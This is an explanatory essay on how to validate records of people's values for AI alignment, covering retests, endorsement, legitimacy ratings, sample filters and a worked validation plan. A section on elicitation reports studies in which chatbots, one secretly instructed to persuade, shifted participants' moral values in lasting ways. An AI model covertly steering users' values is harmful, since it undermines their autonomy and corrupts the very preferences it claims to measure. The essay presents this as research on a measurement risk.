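In OpenAI's larger exercise, *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where opinions differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a language model told to apply its Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Researchers and language models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the rules. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

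The 80% figure doesn't measure whether participants thought the process was legitimate. They never read the rules, and a person can agree with most of a company's conclusions and still object to the company making the final decision. OpenAI lists legitimacy as a limitation of the work, because people may find it hard to follow a process with so many automated steps. It also says it did not check the final proposals with participants, and it reports no ratings of fairness or representation.

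In a follow-up for *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), 685 of the original participants and 297 new people ranked new replies, and the researchers tested whether criteria from the first round predicted the rankings. The reply that scored higher on those criteria was ranked higher a little over 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The researchers could also have asked the returning participants whether they thought OpenAI had treated their contributions fairly, but the study reports no such questions.

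Participants could be asked, for example, whether the criteria were combined fairly. Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants never saw the criteria that others had added, so only the author rated each of those. If the average ratings are equal, a criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one that only its author rated. Some participants might think this gives the author's criterion too much weight, and others might think a good idea shouldn't count half as much because nobody else saw it.

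### A pleasant process or a fair one

The main objection to legitimacy ratings is that people may rate a process highly because they enjoyed it. The chatbot in Moral Graph Elicitation thanked people for their thoughtfulness and called their input invaluable. After 15 minutes of such attention, they might have rated almost any outcome highly. Lee's team met their participants repeatedly over a year, which could have had a similar effect. If ratings mostly measure how pleasant a process was, a developer can raise them by making the interviewer friendlier, without giving participants more influence.

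Defenders of these ratings can reply that acceptance matters whatever produces it, because people have to live with the system. Lee and colleagues give the example of Boston, which used an algorithm to draw up a new schedule of school start times. Its designers wanted to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to the people affected. The community objected, and the city never adopted the schedule. Klingefjord and colleagues add that a good answer isn't enough, because the people who use AI systems should be able to endorse the goals those systems pursue for them.

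The reply is convincing about low ratings, since a developer whose participants reject the outcome has a problem even if the outcome is excellent. It is less convincing about high ratings, because acceptance based on a mistake may disappear when people learn the truth. If the Christian participant discovered that her card could encourage Muslims in their faith, she would probably withdraw her approval. A developer can test whether acceptance survives an accurate account of the process by telling participants how many statements the moderators removed, who took part and who made the final decision, and then asking for the ratings again.

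### Showing people an outcome that ignored them

An experiment could separate the effect of a pleasant process from the effect of real influence. The tester randomly gives half the participants an attentive interview and the other half a plain form. Within each half, some participants then see an outcome that the developer built from their group's answers, while others see one that ignored those answers, with the same layout and explanation. Suppose the average fairness ratings, from 1 to 5, come out like this:

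| | Outcome used their answers | Outcome ignored them |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive interview | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Plain form | 3.5 | 3.3 |

Using people's answers raised the ratings by 0.2, and the interview raised them by 0.9. A developer with these results shouldn't cite the 4.4 rating as evidence that participants had a say.

The outcome that ignores participants' input has to differ from what they asked for. Huang, Liao and colleagues found that about half the ideas in the public's list of principles also appeared in Anthropic's. Participants who saw the company's list might reasonably approve of it because it contains many of their own ideas. The tester should therefore show only the parts where the two lists differ. It also helps to ask separately whether the process was fair and whether the result is acceptable, because people can be happy with rules they had no part in making.

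For Moral Graph Elicitation, the simplest version would show some participants their value's real position and others a random one. If 89% call the real position fair and 87% call the random one fair, the 89% is almost no evidence about the graph. About 250 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall from 89% to 80%, so the original 500 participants would have sufficed. The tester must tell everyone afterwards whether the position they saw was real. Asking them to rate its fairness again at that point would also show how much people mind having been ignored.

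The tester should separately report the ratings of people whose preferred principle lost. People whose principle won have an obvious reason to call the process fair, so the overall average can be high even when most of the losers feel cheated. The tester should also ask people who didn't take part but will be affected by the system. A food pantry's client could read a one-page account of how the algorithm works and say whether it seems fair, and so could a woman who once had to make the girl's decision. Neither will have had a friendly interview beforehand that might raise their rating.

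## What to do when the tests disagree

A record will rarely pass all five tests. The volunteer might repeat her answers perfectly and then reject the card, or approve of the card and keep choosing replies that break it. Averaging the results would hide the conflict, because a failed retest and a rejected card are evidence against different claims. It is better to ask what could have caused the conflict, and then which test bears on what the developer means by "real value", which could be a settled attitude, a disposition that shows in choices, or what the person would accept on reflection.

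### Steady answers and changing ones

An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative", as in the example from Ghafouri and colleagues, will pass every retest. But the record labels her attitude toward informativeness as an attitude toward helpfulness, so it is wrong on all three readings. In this case, the developer should trust a second method that shows how the annotator understood the question. An interviewer can ask her to think aloud while she rates. An analyst can also look for differential item functioning, where two groups answer an item differently even though their other answers are alike. If two annotators understand "helpful" differently, the developer should rewrite the question. If they understand it the same way and still rank replies differently, the developer might train a separate model for each.

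In the opposite case, someone fails a retest because she is learning. Suppose a participant in a kidney survey favours the younger patient throughout the first week. Then her brother starts dialysis, and from that day she favours whoever has waited longest. Keswani and colleagues think AI systems should follow legitimate changes like this and ignore arbitrary ones, but they leave open whether a system should follow the earlier answers, the later ones, an average or none of them.

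If her real values are those she would accept on reflection, the tester should rely on her endorsement, showing her both sets of answers and asking which she stands by. She will probably pick the later set, though she might conclude that her brother's illness had biased her. If her real values are settled attitudes, both sets may have been accurate when she gave them, and the failed retest shows only that the first is out of date. If they are dispositions, the tester should wait and see how she chooses next.

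Economists have run into the same difficulty when pricing things nobody sells, such as clean beaches. Bishop and Boyle (2018), in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, describe two surveys about the effects of an oil spill in Spain. People placed a significantly higher value on those effects in 2006 than in 2009. The survey researchers attributed the drop to the recession, which had left people with less to spend, rather than concluding that the survey was unreliable.

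Bishop and Boyle also warn that if passing a retest means that the two averages don't differ significantly, a noisy study can pass more easily than a precise one. Suppose the average answer falls from €50 to €40. The survey passes if each average has a margin of error of €15, because the fall is not significant, but it fails if each margin is €3. Developers should instead decide beforehand how large a change would matter, and then check that the data rule out a change of that size.

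### Choices their owner rejects, and ideals she never acts on

Suppose a man opens a betting app most nights. A system that infers values from his phone use would put excitement near the top of his profile, and the profile would predict what he does tomorrow evening very well. When he sees the profile, he says this is what he most dislikes about himself. On the dispositional reading, the profile is right. If his real values are those he would accept on reflection, the profile describes a craving, and the developer should trust his rejection of it. The same is true on the settled-attitude reading if he condemns the habit every time someone asks.

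People also disown habits out of embarrassment, so his word alone shouldn't settle it. The tester can look for choices he made to restrain himself, such as setting a deposit limit or giving his wife the password. Those choices are behaviour too, and they support what he says. The prediction and endorsement tests often disagree less once the tester stops treating every bet as equally good evidence of what he values.

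A woman might agree, whenever anyone asks, that keeping up with old friends is among the most important things in her life, yet not have contacted one in four years. The record of her values passes the retest and the endorsement test but fails the prediction test. On the dispositional reading, the record is wrong. On the other two readings it may be right, but the developer needs to know what is stopping her. To find out, an assistant could draft short messages that she only has to approve. If she sends most of them, she probably held the value all along but was shy or short of time. If she turns down ten in a row without giving a reason, the failed predictions deserve more weight, because she didn't act on the ideal even when it took almost no effort.

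### Fair processes and shared mistakes

A fair process can still produce an inaccurate record. Suppose a town invites 100 residents to discuss how a hospital's chatbot should talk about dying. Everyone gets equal time, and 92% call the process fair. A language model writes up the discussion and turns "tell patients the truth if they ask" into "always tell patients the truth". The residents rated the process before anyone had read the write-up, so the 92% is no evidence that the write-up is accurate. On any of the three readings, the town should trust tests that compare the text with what residents think. It could ask them to correct the write-up, or have someone else summarise the transcripts independently. The fairness ratings are still useful because they suggest that residents would accept a corrected version, so the town may not have to repeat the discussion.

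Agreement between methods can mislead as well. A questionnaire and an interview may both make a man look generous because he likes to appear generous. On the dispositional reading, the developer should give more weight to a real choice, such as whether he gives away some of the money he was paid to participate. On the settled-attitude reading, she needs a third method that gives him less reason to impress anyone. On the reflective reading, generosity may be an ideal he sincerely accepts, and she should ask him about it again after showing him what he did with the money.

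Bishop and Boyle describe contingent valuation, a method that comes close to one standard but misses another. It uses surveys to ask people whether they would pay a given sum for, say, a cleaner river. One review compared the survey values with estimates based on what people did, such as how far they travelled to visit a lake. The survey values averaged 0.89 times those estimates, which looks like good agreement. Another review compared survey values with the results of experiments in which people paid real money. The survey values were higher in most cases, with a median ratio of 1.35 and a mean of 2.60 over 28 studies.

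So the same method's estimates look slightly too low against one standard and too high against another. Bishop and Boyle think the cash experiments make the method look worse than it is, because the survey groups in those experiments were often told that their answers would have no effect and so had little reason to answer carefully. To settle such a dispute, a developer has to ask what could have gone wrong in each method rather than count how many methods agree.

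### Elicitation as an influence on values

These conflicts are easier to sort out if people's values stay the same while the tester measures them. A preregistered experiment from September 2026 suggests they may not. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 American adults three tasks in one sitting. For each task, participants read a real dilemma that set personal interests against obligations to others, wrote advice to the person facing it, and answered 19 of the 57 items in a revised version of the PVQ. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay with a partner.

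Participants did the first and third tasks without AI. In the second, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 with each) for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending an action or arguing for any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed list of considerations written by AI.

The main score was the average importance a person gave to personal values (openness to change and self-enhancement) minus the average for social values (conservation and self-transcendence). People who chatted moved toward personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than people who only read, depending on the model, on the PVQ's six-point scale. That is 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentile. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which covers achievement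 and power.

By the end of the third task, which took about six minutes, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and +0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. But the people who had chatted had not returned all the way to their starting scores. Their scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points while the control group's rose by 0.11, so the control group's rise accounted for about a third of the closing of the gap. Thinking through one dilemma after another may itself shift people's scores.

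The third task also used a new dilemma, so the shift may have faded because time passed or because the subject changed. The experiment cannot separate the effect of talking with a chatbot from the effect of thinking for longer, because the chat added about four minutes to the task.

#### Shifts that last

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found an effect that was still there two weeks later, but the chatbot was trying to persuade. In the study, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral subjects.

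| Average rating | Before | Right after | 14–16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people are asked again, even without persuasion, and the neutral scenarios are a poor check on this because their average was already close to the middle. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. Their direct comparison of the two chatbots after two weeks was less decisive than the averages suggest (p = 0.043, after removing two outliers).

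A chatbot that interviews people about their values falls between these two. It isn't told to change anyone's mind, but it chooses which considerations to ask about and may press people to look behind their first answers. Asking participants what they thought of the chatbot won't reveal much about whether it influenced them. In Hong Kong, participants liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as the neutral one and found it no more convincing, and in the American experiment, opinions of the chatbot did not predict whose values shifted.

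#### What this does to a retest

Suppose a developer measures values with the PVQ right after a chatbot interview and again two weeks later. The result depends on when the interview took place.

| First measurement | Second measurement | Effect of a temporary shift |
|---|---|---|
| right after an interview | no new interview | people seem to have changed their minds |
| right after an interview | right after another interview | both scores are off in the same direction, and the retest passes |
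| before the interview | before any further interview | none, unless the interview had a lasting effect |

The second row is the most dangerous because the developer would mistake the bias for stability. Using a different company's model for the second interview might not help, since ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people in nearly the same direction.

Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring values before the conversation, using a method that doesn't depend on it, or measuring again after a delay. A delay alone would not be enough if the interview had the kind of effect seen in Hong Kong. The safest design randomly assigns some people to be interviewed only after the retest. Testers could also use the three 19-item forms from the American experiment. Scores on the forms correlated 0.79 on average, and no item appears on more than one form, so people can't repeat an answer from memory.

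A shift in someone's answers can be an improvement. If the conversation reminded her of a consideration she cares about but had forgotten, the answers she gave afterwards may be better on the reflective reading. But she should then still stand by them a few weeks later. If the shift is gone by the next task, it is hard to describe as something she learned.

### Filters and whose values count

If a developer resolves conflicting results by keeping only the people who pass one of the tests, that filter alone can change the outcome. Suppose 55 of 100 people choose rule B for a chatbot and 45 choose rule A. Supporters of A find the choice easy, and 95% of them give the same answer two weeks later, compared with 60% of B's supporters, who find it a close call. If the developer counts only people who repeated their answer, A wins by 43 to 33, because the filter removes more of the people who found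 the choice hard.

Something similar can happen with harm ratings. In the PluriHarms data, inconsistent annotators tended to see less harm than the others, and dropping them changed some majority verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. So a developer who checked the remaining sample for age, sex and politics would probably find it balanced, even though the filter had removed many of the more permissive raters.

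Other filters would skew the sample in other ways. Dropping everyone whose choices a model can't predict would remove people with unusual values, and dropping those who reject their profiles would remove people who are hard to please. Even asking people to come back is a filter, since those with little free time are less likely to return. Of the 1,410 people in the larger kidney study, only 132 finished all five sessions and passed the attention checks.

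Someone who gives different answers to a hard question should normally stay in the data. Excluding people who get easy control questions wrong is easier to justify, but the developer should set that rule before seeing the results and report the outcome with and without the people it excludes.

### Standards from health research and environmental economics

Two older fields have written rules for judging measurements that lack an answer key. In *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0*, Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee (2024) explain how to assess questionnaires in which patients report on their own health. Reviewers rate nine properties in a fixed order. They start with content validity, which is whether the questions are relevant, whether they cover everything essential, and whether patients understand them as the designers intended. Then they assess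 how the items fit together, whether the questionnaire works the same way in different groups, how reliable it is, and how its scores relate to other measures.

If strong evidence shows that a questionnaire's content is inadequate, reviewers can stop there and advise against using it. Inadequate content is common. One review found 54 quality-of-life questionnaires designed specifically for people with diabetes, and only 27% had sufficient content validity. A developer who follows this order finds out how people understand the questions before spending money on a retest.

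Mokkink and colleagues also give numerical thresholds. Reliability should be at least 0.70, and at least 75% of results should match hypotheses the researchers wrote down beforehand. These thresholds are conventions, and the group updated its guideline mainly through internal discussion. The reliability threshold is very hard to meet for single choices. When two options are equally popular, a kappa of 0.70 means people repeat 85% of their answers. In the kidney study with ten sessions, two answers to the same controversial pair matched about 80% of the time. The threshold makes more sense for a score that combines many answers, because random errors partly cancel out.

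Economists who use surveys to value public goods judge a survey by its content, construct and criterion validity (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017, *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*). A criterion test compares the survey's results with a more trusted measure, such as how people voted in a real referendum. Bishop and Boyle compare the three kinds of validity to the legs of a stool and consider criterion tests the strongest evidence, provided the criterion is itself valid. But Johnston and colleagues point out that most studies can't run such a test, and that anyone who had the criterion might not need the survey.

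The two fields differ most over what to do with a single failure. The health guideline advises against a questionnaire if there is strong evidence that it fails on even one property. Johnston and colleagues would never base the decision on one test. They want researchers to weigh all the evidence, and to judge the sample as a whole instead of individual answers.

If a good method has a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it will pass all four only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time, so rejecting methods for any failure would discard about a third of good ones. But if no single failure can rule a method out, a developer can always find some other result to set against a bad one. A reasonable compromise is to reject a method outright if people misunderstand its questions or if it fails the test that matters most for its intended use. The developer can weigh the other results together.

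The economists Bishop and Boyle argue that a biased estimate can still be useful if researchers know the direction of the bias. For example, if a project's benefits exceed its costs even when the benefits are underestimated, the project is clearly worth doing. Developers can apply the same reasoning to approval ratings. Ratings collected right after a friendly interview are probably too high, so if only half of the participants approve of their profiles even then, the developer can safely conclude that the profiles are poor.

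### Priorities for three uses

Which test matters most depends largely on who would suffer from a mistake and what they could do about it. For three common uses, a defensible order is:

| Priority | Personal assistant | Rule for allocating kidneys | Public principles for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | endorsement | stability | legitimacy |
| 2 | prediction | agreement across methods | agreement across methods |
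| 3 | stability | legitimacy | prediction |
| 4 | agreement across methods | endorsement | stability |
| 5 | legitimacy | prediction | individual endorsement |

A personal assistant acts for the person whose values it records, so if she rejects the record after careful thought, her decision should be final. The man with the betting app, for example, shouldn't get an assistant that finds him better odds. Prediction comes second, because an assistant that misjudges what she would choose is a nuisance even if she likes its description of her. Stability matters less than it seems, since the assistant can ask her again. Legitimacy comes last, because no one else has to live by her profile.

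With kidneys, the people who answer the survey are usually not the patients whose lives depend on the rule. If respondents would have ranked two patients differently a week later or in another question format, the rule's choice between them is arbitrary, and the patient who loses has a serious complaint. Stability and agreement across methods therefore come first. If answers change because people are learning, the developer should give them more time and information before she fixes the rule. Legitimacy comes next, and the ratings should include patients on the waiting list. Prediction comes last because the only choices to predict are usually answers to more imaginary cases, and a model could predict those very well by copying prejudices that respondents would disown, such as a dislike of obese patients.

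For public principles, the most important test is whether people accept how the developer chose them, including people whose views lost and people who didn't take part. Agreement across methods is second. If similar groups produce different principles in an online vote and in a series of discussions, the result depends heavily on the format. Prediction also matters, because a principle that doesn't help predict which replies people prefer is probably too vague to guide a model. Stability can rank lower, since individual changes of mind may cancel out in the total, though the developer should check that they do. Whether participants recognise their own records matters least, because the model doesn't follow any one person's record.

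### A validation plan with numbers

Suppose a developer has built a chatbot that interviews people and writes a one-page profile of how each person wants to be advised. She wants to know whether a personal assistant should rely on these profiles. She plans to test the chatbot on 200 people, using 40 two-option dilemmas. For each person, she draws 30 dilemmas at random for the first day, repeats 10 of those after two weeks, and holds back the 10 not drawn. Because she draws them at random, the repeated and held-out dilemmas should be about equally hard.

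Before recruiting participants, she asks 15 other people to explain each dilemma in their own words, and rewrites the ones they misread. She then randomly splits the 200 participants into two groups.

| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 30 dilemmas, written reasons, then the interview | 30 dilemmas and written reasons |
| Day 15 | 10 repeated dilemmas | 10 repeated dilemmas, then the interview |
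| Day 29 | 10 new dilemmas, then two profiles | 10 new dilemmas, then two profiles |

For the second method, every participant explains three of their choices in writing before talking to the chatbot. Two trained coders who never see the profiles score these explanations on four values, including honesty and letting people decide for themselves. The chatbot scores the same values from its interview. Both methods depend on how people present themselves, but only the chatbot's scores depend on a language model. On the last day, participants see their own profile and a stranger's, without identifying details and in random order, and say whether each one describes them.

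To get 200 people to finish, the developer will need about 700 recruits if only 29% complete three valid sessions, as in the larger kidney study. She would need about 225 if 89% return, as in the Hong Kong study, where 47 of 53 people came back after two weeks. She should compare the first-day answers of people who dropped out with those of people who stayed. If she plans to use the answers to build an assistant, she should tell participants. Johnston and colleagues stress that people have more reason to answer truthfully when they believe their answers could affect a decision.

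#### How precise the results will be

If 85% of the 200 approve of their own profile, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 80% and 90%. That margin covers only the luck of who was in the sample, and the developer still has to compare the 85% with approval of strangers' profiles.

The 10 held-out choices give 2,000 answers in total, but answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the formula for correlated judges applies here too. If a model's successes on one person's choices correlate at 0.1, ten choices count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) = 5.3 independent ones, and the 2,000 answers count as about 1,050. If the profile-based predictions also differ from the majority answer on a quarter of the choices, the margin of error on the gain in accuracy is about 3 points. Allowing for correlation in the same way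 for the repeated dilemmas gives a margin of about 5 points on the difference between the two groups' repeat rates.

Ten repeats are too few to judge any one person, so the developer has no basis for removing anyone who scores badly.

#### Writing down what counts as failure

She fixes the following rules before she collects any data, and lists them in order of priority for a personal assistant.

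| Test | The method fails if... |
|---|---|
| Endorsement with a decoy | approval of people's own profiles is less than 15 points above approval of strangers' |
| Held-out choices | predictions gain less than a quarter of the room between the majority answer and the repeat rate |
| Repeated dilemmas | group B repeats fewer than 70% of its answers |
| Second method | fewer than 6 of 8 written predictions hold |
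| Influence of the interview | group A's repeat rate is more than 5 points below group B's |

There are eight predictions, two for each of the four values. The first is that the chatbot's score will correlate at least 0.40 with the coders' score for the same value, and the second is that this correlation will be higher than any with a different value. Mokkink and colleagues require 75% of predictions to be correct, which is six of the eight. Only group B's repeats set the ceiling for the held-out choices, because group B had not yet used the chatbot.

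The 70% rule follows from the size of the sample. If the majority answer is right 62% of the time and people repeat fewer than 70% of their answers, the room for improvement is under 8 points. A quarter of that is under 2 points, which is less than the 3-point margin of error, so the study couldn't tell a useful profile from a useless one. The 15-point rule is more a matter of judgment, and another developer might reasonably set it at 10 or 20. Whatever the threshold, she can't lower it after seeing the results.

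Suppose people approve of 85% of their own profiles and 66% of strangers', a gap of 19 points. Group B repeats 80% of its answers and group A 78%. Seven of the eight predictions about the second method hold. But the profile-based predictions are right on 64% of the held-out choices, and the majority answer is right on 62%. The gain is 2 points out of a possible 18, less than the 4.5 the rule required.

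The method passed the test that matters most for this use but failed the next one. The developer could let the assistant use the profile to decide which considerations to mention and how to explain them, since people recognise themselves in it. She shouldn't let it accept a job offer or respond to a family quarrel on someone's behalf, because it would predict that person's choice hardly better than it could with no information about them. To find out what is missing, she can show some of the participants the choices of theirs that the model got wrong and ask whether they stand by them. If most do, the interview has left out something that matters to them, and she should add questions about it and test the new version on different people.

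If the profiles had instead predicted people's behavior accurately, but people had liked them no better than a stranger's profile, she should not let the assistant act on them at all. She could predict what people do, but she would have no evidence that they want help doing more of it.
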